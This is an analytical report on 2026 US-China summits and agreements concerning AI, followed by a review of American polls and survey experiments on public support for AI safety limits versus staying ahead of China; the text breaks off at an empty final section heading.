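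China's foreign ministry responded to the export controls in Amodei's plan by rejecting attempts to hold back Chinese technology and calling for cooperation instead of confrontation. At a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies in New Delhi, Xi asked countries to encourage open-source AI and mentioned a proposal for a global pact on AI governance. These statements sound more cooperative than Trump's posts, but releasing models openly would make limits harder to enforce, because nobody can recall a model that others have already downloaded.

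### What did Trump and Xi agree?

Less than two weeks after Trump's refusal, Xi came to Washington for three days. The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) lists the results:

- an extension of the truce on tariffs;
- a Chinese promise to buy American coal;
- plans for lower tariffs on up to $30 billion of goods each way;
- a new channel for talks on AI.

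The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The term covers ordinary AI here, so the dialogue is not evidence that either government is discussing a ban on systems that far exceed humans.

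At the end of September, Trump signed an accord, which he called morally binding, with the leading American AI companies. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to supervise them. In October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new unit to coordinate federal work on AI, so that the United States would keep leading the world in it.

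On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, which weakened Trump as a negotiating partner. Guo Shan, an economist at the consultancy Hutong Research, said in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that Trump now had less room to deliver whatever he had promised Xi. The election result alone does not show that voters wanted limits on AI, because they had many reasons for their choices.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened its chip controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Under the new rule, which took effect on the day of the meeting, exporters need a licence to ship those chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the customer has its headquarters in the United States. China's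 commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures.

Before the meeting, Trump told the assembled leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements". Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* quotes him opposing any "globalist regulation" that would "control and stifle" it. The day before, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney had called the lack of global rules an "enormous risk". According to the Chinese record of the talks, Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control.

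Trump nevertheless said that he and Xi had agreed on guardrails. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two discussed superintelligence without defining it. Trump also told Fox News that both wanted moderate regulation for safety. His two positions are compatible if he wants rules that Washington and Beijing choose for themselves but opposes any international body that could bind the United States. Without a published text, though, nobody can tell what the guardrails would forbid.

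The most specific result was the understanding that humans must take part in major military decisions, which Bessent described to CNBC the next day. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he insists that this has "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories still need to keep their lead. The understanding was easy for him to defend because it would not slow any laboratory down. A campaigner for narrow red lines could make the same argument about other dangerous uses of AI.

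TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. It might require a commander to approve every strike, or only the operation as a whole. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, adds that China's foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems. The idea was only partly new, since Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

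The next meeting was due to take place at the summit of the G20 group of large economies in Miami on 14 and 15 December. *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (AiF, 2026) quotes Trump as saying that Xi would attend. Campaigners had little reason to expect a breakthrough on AI there. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) had reported that the United States was hollowing out the summit's agenda. AsiaOne expected the two leaders would also have to settle the unfinished tariff cuts and the future of the truce in Miami. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* had given governments until the end of December to reach an agreement, and by the beginning of that month they had announced none.

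The latest news in early December came from Washington. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the American companies in the September accord promised to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They want the independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027.

### Talk, channels and binding limits

People on every side can exaggerate these results. Supporters of limits may present a friendly summit as the start of a treaty, and opponents may warn that Trump is handing control of American AI to Beijing. The table sorts the main results by what they require.

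| Result | Kind | What it obliges anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails discussed in Shenzhen | Talk | Nothing that either government has published |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Talk | A spoken understanding, with no published rules or monitoring |
| AI incident channel and "Super Intelligence Dialogue" | Channel | To talk, and to exchange warnings once the channel works |
| White House accord with AI companies | Voluntary promise | Internal controls and outside audits for the companies that signed |
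| American rule on chips in foreign data centres | Binding, but only on exporters | To obtain a licence before shipping to five named countries |

The only legally binding measure restricts China's access to computing power. It does not limit what American companies build, and China did not agree to it. The United States and China have no agreement that binds either country to limit its own frontier AI development.

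A channel can still help officials keep an accident from looking like an attack, because they know whom to call, and the people who run it could later run something more ambitious. But this one had not started working by mid-November. Guo thought safety talks had probably become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China, because Beijing could see the Americans fighting among themselves and did not know whom to talk to.

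### Why did the two governments start talking about AI?

Campaigners would like the answer to be that they persuaded them. The order of events supports this only in part.

Trade diplomacy explains the meetings best. Sanders was already referring to Trump's planned visit to Beijing in April, and by 1 July officials had discussed meetings in Shenzhen and Miami. Both came before the attack on Hugging Face. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the earlier summits produced mostly trade arrangements, with better communication about AI risks as one item among several. Leaders who meet four times in a year need things to announce, and a channel for talking about AI requires neither of them to give anything up.

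But trade doesn't explain why they chose a channel for AI incidents in particular. One obvious explanation is the summer's attacks, which showed that an American company's test could harm outsiders without anyone ordering it. A president can want a hotline for that danger and still call a robot takeover a hoax. The timing fits this explanation, but officials could also have been working on the idea since the spring. A record of who first proposed the channel, and when, would help settle the question.

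The insiders' warnings had a clearer effect on the industry than on governments. On 4 June, seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause. The incidents therefore did not create the insiders' concern, but they probably brought in many more supporters. Altman said the breach was the first he had felt "viscerally", and it led OpenAI to pause some of its own training. He had spoken to White House officials before Trump publicly ridiculed the idea of a slowdown. The employees had asked for an international effort to develop tools for pacing, but the September agreement included no such effort. At most, the employees may have helped make AI safety a normal subject for the two presidents to discuss.

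Public opinion is the hardest influence to trace. Trump had noticed the opposition to data centres, since he complained of a conspiracy against them, and he signed the accord with the companies five weeks before an election. But he also answered the public's worries by promising to win the race, which suggests that he didn't expect voters to punish him for refusing to slow down. The Democrats' victory came too late to explain anything in September. One analyst told CNA that Trump "desperately needed a win" in Shenzhen after his party's losses, which may explain the warmth of the meeting better than what the leaders said about AI.

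The coming months will be a rough test of how much the AI channel depends on the trade talks. The tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects relations to become more confrontational once the new Congress meets. If the truce collapses and American and Chinese officials still use the channel, fear of incidents must matter to both governments apart from trade. If they abandon it at the first quarrel over chips or rare earths, it was probably little more than a product of the trade talks.

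## What do people say when safety is set against staying ahead of China?

Trump answered public worries about AI by promising to stay ahead of China. Whether American voters accept that answer depends heavily on how pollsters word the question. Large majorities favour caution when it seems to have no downside, but opinion is more divided when the question mentions that the United States might fall behind.

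In December 2025, Fox News asked registered voters to choose between a careful approach, to manage potential risks to the United States, and rapid advancement, to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach, according to *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025). But judging by Balara's account of the question, Fox News did not tell voters that the United States would lose its lead by being careful. Voters who thought American companies could be careful and still stay ahead could choose the careful approach without giving anything up.

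In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked voters about this trade-off directly. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if these might mean giving up the lead to China. Republicans were less keen on regulation than Democrats, but more Republicans wanted it than opposed it. Swartz gives no percentages for the trade-off, so the size of the majority is unclear.

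Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026), a short summary on the site Political Wire, describes a Politico poll in September that was less encouraging for advocates of limits. In the poll, 63 per cent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split over whether it was acceptable to slow down, and potentially fall behind, to reduce that risk.

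Other pollsters asked about safety and competition without making people choose. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports how important Americans think it is for their country to lead, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) covers the speed of AI and the contest with China. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked people to rate a list of goals for the government. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) report the answers.

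| Pollster | Date and sample | What people had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, reported by Balara | 12–15 December 2025; 1,001 registered voters | A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Change Research, reported by Swartz | 3–7 April 2026; 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if they potentially cede the lead to China | A majority for stricter rules |
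| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June 2026; 3,488 adults | How important it is that the US is the world's leader in developing AI | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |
| Politico, reported by Goddard | September 2026 | Whether it is acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce the risk to humanity | Split |
| CBS News with YouGov | 16–18 September 2026; 2,051 adults | The speed of AI development and competition with China, as separate matters | Most want AI slowed; most want the US to develop it faster than China |
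| AP-NORC, reported by Labow | 24–28 September 2026; 2,140 adults | How important each of several goals should be to the government | About 80% rate human control extremely or very important; slightly under half say so of competing with China |

The mention of falling behind probably explains part of the gap between Fox's 80 per cent and Politico's split. But the polls were taken nine months apart, and by September 2026 Amodei had called for pacing and Trump had refused, so some people may have been siding with a politician. The proposals also differ. "Stricter rules" sounds like what governments already do with medicines and cars, while "slow down" is a stronger demand. Only an experiment that shows different wordings to randomly chosen groups can separate these causes.

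In May 2026 Fox asked voters whether regulation should prioritise protecting the public interest or promoting innovation, without mentioning a foreign rival. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports that 80 per cent chose the public interest and 19 per cent innovation, almost exactly the same split as in December, when the question mentioned China. The questions were different, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that mentioning China does not by itself win many people over to the case for speed. Telling them that the United States might lose could matter more.

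### Slower, but faster than China

In the CBS poll, most Americans wanted AI development to slow down, but most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China.

Both wishes can be met, because the United States can slow down and still move faster than China. If American AI improved by ten units a year and Chinese AI by seven, American companies could cut their pace to eight and still be improving faster. This is close to Amodei's plan for a slowdown within the limits of the American lead. The two wishes are also consistent with an agreement under which both countries slow down in proportion.

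But few Americans think the United States has the lead that Amodei wants to use up. When Pew Research Center asked which country was more advanced in developing AI, 36 per cent said China, 12 per cent said the United States, 18 per cent called them about equal and 33 per cent weren't sure. The specialist estimates described earlier put the United States six or seven months ahead. Someone who thinks China is already ahead will think a proposal to slow down means falling further behind, unless China slows down even more. An advocate of pacing may therefore have to persuade people that the United States is ahead before they will consider using up some of the lead, and politicians who constantly warn about losing the race make that harder.

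Another possible explanation is that people judge each statement separately, without considering whether their answers fit together. In March 2025, Change Research similarly found that most voters preferred stricter rules even if these made American companies less competitive, and that most also wanted to maintain the American lead and slow China's progress. Swartz concludes that voters want both but choose safety when they have to choose. Politico's result makes that conclusion less certain than it seemed in April.

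The published CBS findings don't settle whether people who want a slowdown would still want one if China carried on at full speed. A pollster could ask them that directly. The findings do show very little support for stopping AI completely, which helps the case for pacing more than the case for a general pause. A ban on superintelligence is a different proposal, since it wouldn't affect most AI.

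### Where do the parties differ?

Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans want the government to give priority to keeping humans in control of AI, but that the parties disagree much more about the importance of leading other countries in AI. The table compares answers from several polls.

| Position | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation should put the public interest before innovation (Fox News, May 2026) | 83% | 77% |
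| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, September 2026) | 76% | 54% |
| It is extremely or very important that the US leads (Pew, June 2026, including people who lean towards a party) | 34% | 54% |
| The US should coordinate with other countries on regulation instead of acting independently (Fox News, May 2026) | about 60% | about 40% |

The parties are 22 points apart on whether AI is developing too fast, as far apart as they are on leadership, so they disagree about more than China. However, people can think AI is developing too fast because of jobs or electricity bills as well as loss of control, and some Republicans may hear the question as a criticism of Trump. Even after Trump had publicly rejected a slowdown, a majority of Republicans said that AI was moving too fast.

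Caring about the lead is compatible with wanting regulation, and older Americans are more likely than younger ones to favour each. In Pew's survey, 56 per cent of people aged 65 and over thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead, against 26 per cent of those under 30. In Fox's May poll, 88 per cent of older voters would put the public interest before innovation, compared with 66 per cent of voters under 30.

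The split over coordination is the most awkward for advocates of a treaty. Voters favoured coordination by 51 to 49, and independents were evenly divided. People who want the United States to act alone are already receptive to the race argument. But other surveys suggest that particular ways of coordinating with other countries may be more popular than the abstract idea.

### Wanting to lead and trusting an international body

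RAND surveyed 2,000 adults in the spring of 2025 and asked them to rate the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 to 10. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 37 per cent gave it a 10 and 72 per cent gave it at least a 6. The figures for concern about Chinese leadership were almost the same. RAND took these results as strong agreement with the Trump administration's view of the race.

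That is more enthusiasm than Pew found a year later, but the scales differ. A 6 out of 10 is not far above neutral. Only about 56 per cent gave a score of 8 or more, which is closer to the 43 per cent in Pew's survey who said "extremely" or "very" important.

Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, report another part of what appears to be the same survey. They asked whom people would trust to oversee the most powerful AI systems. The six choices were the US government, another country's government, a company, a partnership between government and business, a partnership of several countries, and nobody.

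People preferred the multinational and public-private partnerships, although they had just rated American dominance as very important and Chinese dominance very unfavourably. This helps advocates because it weakens the assumption that anyone who wants America to lead must reject international oversight. People can want American companies to build the best AI and still doubt that the US government alone should oversee it.

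These people might still reject a limit. An overseer might test models without slowing anyone down, and a "multinational partnership" could mean the United States and its allies, without China. The question also left out the possibility that other countries might vote against American interests. Still, Sargent and colleagues found something that Fox's question could not show, because Fox offered voters only coordination or independence and did not specify what would be coordinated.

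### When people hear that others might cheat

The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland asks respondents for a decision only after giving them a briefing and having them judge the strongest arguments on each side. Its researchers write the briefing and the arguments, and experts from both sides review them. Most polls, by contrast, give respondents a few seconds to consider a question they may never have thought about.

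*Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a questionnaire by the Program for Public Consultation, presented 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025 with a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, which can fire on a target without a human deciding to do so. The treaty would let weapons use AI to find targets but require a human to make the final decision. A United Nations agency would inspect members' weapons, and members would put pressure on countries that stayed out. The questionnaire presents respondents with four arguments.

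| Order | Argument | Found it convincing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | For: weapons that operate on their own are too risky and could kill thousands of civilians | 81% |
| 2 | Against: AI is more accurate and protects soldiers, and countries or terrorists who refuse to sign, or cheat, will gain an advantage | 60% |
| 3 | Against: existing treaties already forbid weapons that kill indiscriminately | 64% |
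| 4 | For: nobody can know how the weapons will behave in a real war, so it is better to ban them | 74% |

The argument against signing ends, "We should not tie our arm behind our back," nearly the same image that McBride and Thierer use against AI safety treaties. Six in ten people found that argument convincing, and 74 per cent of the whole sample then favoured working for the treaty. At least 34 per cent must therefore have found the argument convincing and still favoured working for the treaty.

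Republicans were somewhat more likely than Democrats to find the objection convincing, by 65 per cent to 58, but support for the treaty was almost equal, at 75 per cent of Republicans and 77 per cent of Democrats. Support was lowest among independents, at 63 per cent. Less than a year later, six in ten Republicans told Fox that the United States should act independently on AI regulation. One possible reason for the difference is that the Maryland respondents were judging a specific danger and remedy. If so, advocates might do better to describe what a treaty would forbid than to ask for international cooperation in general.

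This is the best evidence on whether support survives the race argument, but it applies only partly to frontier AI. The treaty would forbid one use of AI and leave companies free to build more capable models, so respondents didn't have to weigh slower medical research or lost economic growth. It is closer to a narrow red line than to a pause, and its subject is close to that of the understanding Trump and Xi reached in November 2026 about military decisions. The warning about cheats also shared a paragraph with claims about accuracy and soldiers' safety, so the 60 per cent figure measures the response to all of them together. The warning did not mention China, and respondents heard an argument for the treaty last. They came from panels that people volunteer to join, which can differ from the public in ways that weighting doesn't correct.

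Support has also fallen by seven points since March 2024, when it was 81 per cent, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Over the same period, changes in support for five proposals to regulate AI at home ranged from a four-point fall to a two-point rise. The seven-point fall therefore probably has more to do with weapons or treaties than with AI regulation in general, though two surveys are too few to show a trend.

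### Polls that campaigners and companies pay for

Groups with a stake in the answer have paid for many of the polls that campaigners and lobbyists quote. The polls' numbers may be accurate, but the sponsor decides which alternatives respondents are offered.

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for a more cautious approach to AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters, recruited through opt-in web panels, and made them choose between pairs of policies. The pairs included a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe, which amounts to a conditional pause. The institute published the results in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

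| Choice | For the first policy | For the second policy | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ban, or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| A ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |

Either 63 or 21 per cent of voters chose to ban more powerful AI, depending on the alternative they were offered. The institute interprets the support for a ban as mostly a refusal to leave AI unregulated. Campaigners and opponents could each quote an accurate figure that favours their side, so anyone quoting one should say what the alternative was.

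A popular claim that voters reject the race comes from an earlier poll by the same institute. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reports that in June 2024, 75 per cent of each party preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. But in the poll, the careful approach meant preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, which gave people who feared China a reason to choose it too. Fox, which does not campaign for limits, found a similar majority 18 months later, so the sponsor's wording is unlikely to explain the whole result.

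In the autumn of 2025, the Future of Life Institute published *Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, a survey of 2,000 adults by the firm Bryson Gillette. Just under two-thirds favoured an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. Respondents rated each approach separately, so they could support both. About six in ten also called competing with other countries a good reason to develop AI as capable as human experts, and nearly as many said so of superhuman AI, so the institute's opponents could cite majorities from the same poll.

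Polls by industry groups also find majorities for their side. The *National Tracking Poll* (2025) from TechNet, which represents technology companies, found that 69 per cent of registered voters would be concerned if adversaries like China were winning the AI race. This is unsurprising. People can worry about both that and losing control of AI, and a question that mentions only one of these worries does not show which is stronger.

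### How much do voters care, and what if China cheated?

People who prefer safety to speed in a poll may not think about AI when they vote. In a July 2026 survey from the news outlet Puck (2026), only 4 per cent named AI as one of the two most important issues facing the country, half as many as named crime. The figure may have risen since, because the attack on Hugging Face became public that month. Data centres also featured prominently in several of the autumn's election campaigns, but people who vote against them because of their noise or electricity use do not necessarily support a treaty with China.

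Dissatisfied voters also have no obvious party to turn to. In the AP-NORC poll, only 31 per cent approved of how Trump was handling AI, but 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. A president risks little by disappointing a majority on an issue that few people vote on and where the other party has no clear advantage.

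These pollsters also did not test how support for a limit would change during a real dispute over cheating. American intelligence agencies might report a hidden data centre, China might deny it, and the two governments might argue for months while the president's rivals accused him of giving away the lead. The Maryland respondents read half a sentence about cheats, which accused no particular country and described no evidence. Pollsters could test this more closely by asking people whether they support an agreement with China on frontier AI, telling them that inspectors suspect a violation but cannot prove it, and asking again. They would also need to offer choices other than staying in or leaving, such as demanding an inspection or suspending the limit for a few months, because a government would have those options too.

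## Which messages change minds in experiments?

The polls can't show how much the mention of falling behind China mattered, because each one asked different people at a different time. An experiment solves this problem by splitting one sample into groups at random, showing each group a different message and asking everyone the same questions. The groups differ at first only by chance, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the message caused the difference. A conjoint experiment applies the same idea to the parts of a policy. Each person chooses between two invented proposals whose features a computer has picked at random. From thousands of such choices, researchers can work out how much each feature adds to a proposal's appeal.

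### Three messages about an arms race

The experiment closest to the race argument is more than eight years old. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, report a survey of 2,000 American adults by the polling firm YouGov in June 2018, long before ChatGPT. Everyone read that, according to leading analysts, an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in AI for weapons, surveillance, hacking and propaganda. A quarter of the sample read nothing else. The others each read one of three additions:

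- The nationalist message said that some military and technology leaders wanted the government to invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo by a national security official, who compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project.
- The war-risk message warned that both countries might rush to deploy military AI they could not fully understand or control, and that accidents could escalate to nuclear weapons. It quoted Elon Musk calling national competition over AI the "most likely cause of World War Three".
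- The common-humanity message gave the same warning in the same words, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking. He said that AI "could be the worst event in the history of our civilization", but also that researchers could create AI for the good of the world.

People then rated their agreement with two statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if that meant giving up some of its advantages. The examples of cooperation were joint research and common safety standards, which are milder than a cap on development.

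The table shows the share of each group that agreed and the average score among people who gave an opinion, calculated from the published answers.

| Message | Invest more: agree | Invest more: average | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening text only | 49.4% | 0.62 | 48.5% | 0.55 |
| Nationalist | 47.8% | 0.54 | 45.9% | 0.44 |
| War risk | 46.1% | 0.43 | 50.3% | 0.61 |
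| Common humanity | 49.7% | 0.61 | 51.2% | 0.60 |

Only the war-risk message had a clear effect. It lowered support for military investment but did not clearly raise support for cooperation. Zhang and Dafoe write that it reduced agreement with investment by 27 per cent, which a campaigner could easily misread as 27 percentage points. The share that agreed fell by about three points, and the average score fell by 0.19, or about 31 per cent of its starting value. The 27 per cent may be a proportional fall in the average score, estimated slightly differently, or a fall of 0.27 on the scale, reported as a percentage. Neither explanation matches the published answers exactly. Zhang and Dafoe's summary more safely says that the message "slightly decreases" support.

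Even this small effect could be due to chance. With three messages and two statements, there were six chances to find an effect. If none of the messages had any effect, six independent tests at the usual 5 per cent level would still produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time.

The war-risk and common-humanity messages contain the same warning about accidents and nuclear escalation, but only the war-risk message lowered support for investment. If the warning were enough to persuade people, both messages should have lowered it. Musk's sentence in the war-risk message may have worked because it blamed competition between nations, or Hawking's hopeful ending to the common-humanity message may have cancelled out the fear. An advocate who repeats the warning without knowing which sentence mattered might have no effect. People might also respond differently to Musk today, since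 he now owns an AI company that competes in the race.

The nationalist message did not raise support for military investment, and average support fell slightly. Everyone in the experiment, including the comparison group, had just read that an arms race with China was beginning. The experiment therefore shows that repeating the race narrative added no support, but advocates of limits can't use it as evidence that the race argument is weak, because it didn't measure the effect of the first exposure.

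### Wanting to compete and to cooperate

Zhang and Dafoe also compared each person's two answers and found a correlation of −0.05, so knowing one answer was almost no help in predicting the other. Many people evidently wanted the United States both to outcompete China and to cooperate with it. If people had thought the country had to choose, those who agreed with one statement would mostly have disagreed with the other, and the correlation would have been close to −1.

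They report that 29 per cent of the people who favoured cooperation also favoured investment. That looks too low. About half of all respondents favoured investment, and the correlation between the two views was so close to zero that supporters of cooperation should have favoured it about as often as everyone else. The figure seems more likely to be the share of all people with an opinion who agreed with both statements.

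The strongest correlation in *Appendix C* of their study, −0.12 after the war-risk message, is still very weak. Warning people about an arms race therefore did little to convince them that they had to choose between military investment and cooperation. In *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the chapter on this experiment, Zhang and Dafoe suggest testing opinion articles or videos that explain how military investment would make cooperation less likely.

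Not every advocate of limits would want to send that message. If people see no conflict between leading and cooperating, that helps advocates who defend pacing as a way to use up part of the American lead. Advocates of a treaty that gives up the lead will eventually have to address the conflict, because opponents will point it out. The newer survey by Sargent and colleagues suggests that Americans still want both to lead and to cooperate.

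### Safety is popular, "international" less so

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, describe a much larger and newer experiment. In December 2025 the survey company Dynata questioned 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country. This was a conjoint experiment, so it tested the features of rules and not the wording of a message. Each proposal had three features, and each feature had two possible values:

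- its purpose was to protect people from AI's harms, or to strengthen innovation;
- governments wrote the rules, or technology firms did;
- the rules applied nationally, or internationally.

Each person made nine choices, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in war.

A proposal's purpose mattered most. People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56 per cent of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44 per cent, a gap of 12 points. These figures understate the preference because both proposals had the same purpose in 43 per cent of the pairs. When the purposes differed, people picked safety about 60 per cent of the time. The gaps for the other two features were only about a quarter as large, so when one proposal was national and the other international, people picked the international one about 53 per cent of the time.

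An average of 60 per cent choosing safety can come from very different publics. Everyone might lean slightly towards safety, or a fifth of people might always choose it while the rest pick at random. A campaigner would treat them differently, because the second public contains a committed minority who might vote on the issue.

The results also differ between countries.

| Country | Purpose | Who writes the rules | National or international |
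|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | No clear preference, leaning to safety | Governments | National |
| Germany | Safety, strongly | Governments | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety, strongly | Governments | International |
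| United States | Safety, strongly | Governments | No clear preference |

The United States and China, whose agreement matters most, were the only two countries where people did not prefer international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this to trade and environmental politics, where people's preferences reflect their country's competitive position. Whatever the reason, an American advocate gains much more by stressing that a proposal protects people than by stressing that it is international. In China, calling a proposal international could even put people off, though Chinese respondents may have hesitated to depart from official positions in a survey.

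None of the proposals mentioned a rival, so defenders of racing can object that "innovation" sounds much less urgent than "staying ahead of China". The responses to the questions about war partly address this objection. Before answering, people read about the advantages AI could bring in battle as well as its risks. They preferred safety as strongly as they did in the questions about the workplace, and they preferred international rules more strongly. But an advantage in battle is not the same as the permanent dominance that defenders of racing predict.

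People on the left and right made similar choices, which seems to conflict with the gap between American Democrats and Republicans on international coordination. This is probably because Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology with questions about income equality, public ownership and the responsibilities of government. The answers may be a poor guide to how an American feels about China or the United Nations. However, people who thought their country should work with others even at some cost to its sovereignty were more in favour of international rules.

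The preference for safety was also stronger among people who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or who expected it to affect them personally. Lundgren and Tallberg randomly assigned the proposals but not people's fears, so they did not test whether a frightening message would make people choose safety. People who already worry about AI may simply be more cautious in general.

### How many countries, and who leads?

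An earlier conjoint experiment addressed more directly the worry that other countries will not take part. In *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, a set of presentation slides, Gallego, Kuo and Raviv report on a polling firm's survey of 45,135 adults in the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan and India between June and August 2024. The experiment used hypothetical agreements that varied in how many of the world's 195 countries took part (40, 80, 120 or 160), who led the drafting, how strong the enforcement was, and which problem the agreement covered.

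Across the six countries combined, people cared most about broad participation, and they also strongly supported some forms of enforcement. Both results suggest that people want others to be bound too, as treaty advocates hope and defenders of racing would expect. But an agreement among 160 countries could still leave out China or the United States. The experiment doesn't show whether an American would prefer a treaty with 160 members that excludes China to one with 40 that includes it, though the smaller treaty would be far more useful for limiting frontier AI.

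People in all six countries preferred the United Nations as leader to the United States, China, the European Union, or India and Brazil together. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would lead instead. This makes practical sense, since those two countries have the most to give up, but it may be less popular than a UN process that neither of them would accept.

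Gallego and colleagues also found that when they asked people directly about their concerns, autonomous weapons and job losses came up most, but when people chose between agreements, those on data privacy did better. They could not explain the mismatch, though they raise the possibility that people think governments can do more about privacy. If so, advocates of limits can't assume that people most want a treaty on the danger they fear most, because people also have to believe that the treaty would work.

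### Arguments about cost and fear

Using large samples in the same six countries, *Preferences over AI Regulation* (Gallego and Kuo, 2024) tested arguments about the risks of AI, the costs of regulating it, and the alternatives to government regulation. All three kinds of argument could change support for regulation in most countries. On most topics, arguments about the costs reduced support the most.

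The race argument also involves a loss, that of the lead. If people respond to that loss as they did to the costs in this study, it could reduce support more than a warning about risk would increase it. But the conference abstract for the study doesn't list falling behind China among the costs, and it covers topics such as discrimination and misinformation, not limits on frontier AI. Zhang and Dafoe's nationalist message didn't test this either, because it was a case for more spending and didn't mention what a country would lose by cooperating.

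Some campaigners doubt that warnings of extinction work. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that such warnings have not led to sustained public mobilisation because people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and see no connection between the warning and their own lives. Two findings are consistent with this, though neither is good evidence for it. People who expect AI to affect them personally have a stronger preference for safety, and the Hawking message failed in 2018. But that message never named extinction, and Americans had seen far less of AI then.

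Messages about concrete harms also have a drawback for campaigners who want an international agreement. A worker who fears for her job has a reason to support rules at home, but no obvious reason to support a deal with China. The danger of losing control of AI crosses borders, so campaigners who leave it out to reach more people lose their main argument for involving China.

### What do survey experiments leave out?

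People in these experiments answered within minutes of reading a text, but a campaign needs opinions to last for months, through news stories and attacks from opponents. The Maryland treaty questionnaire did give people arguments from both sides, but everyone saw the same ones, so it cannot show what difference any single argument made.

Some respondents hardly read the survey, which makes messages look weaker than they are. Lundgren and Tallberg checked for this by hiding an instruction to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok" in a question about news sources. Their results held when they counted only the people who followed it. That check matters less for a campaigner because real audiences are not paying attention either.

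Small samples are a more serious problem in three online pilots. In the first, which had 42 participants, people who imagined a crisis over a Chinese AI breakthrough then rated cooperation between the United States and China as more likely than other participants did. In a later pilot, 40 Americans considered a similar crisis, but the scenario had no clear effect on their support for cooperation. The other pilot asked 39 people whom they would trust to control superintelligence, and it had no clear effect either. With about 20 people in a group, researchers can reliably detect only effects more than five times as large as that of the war-risk message, so these pilots are too small to guide the choice of a campaign message.

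### The experiment nobody seems to have run

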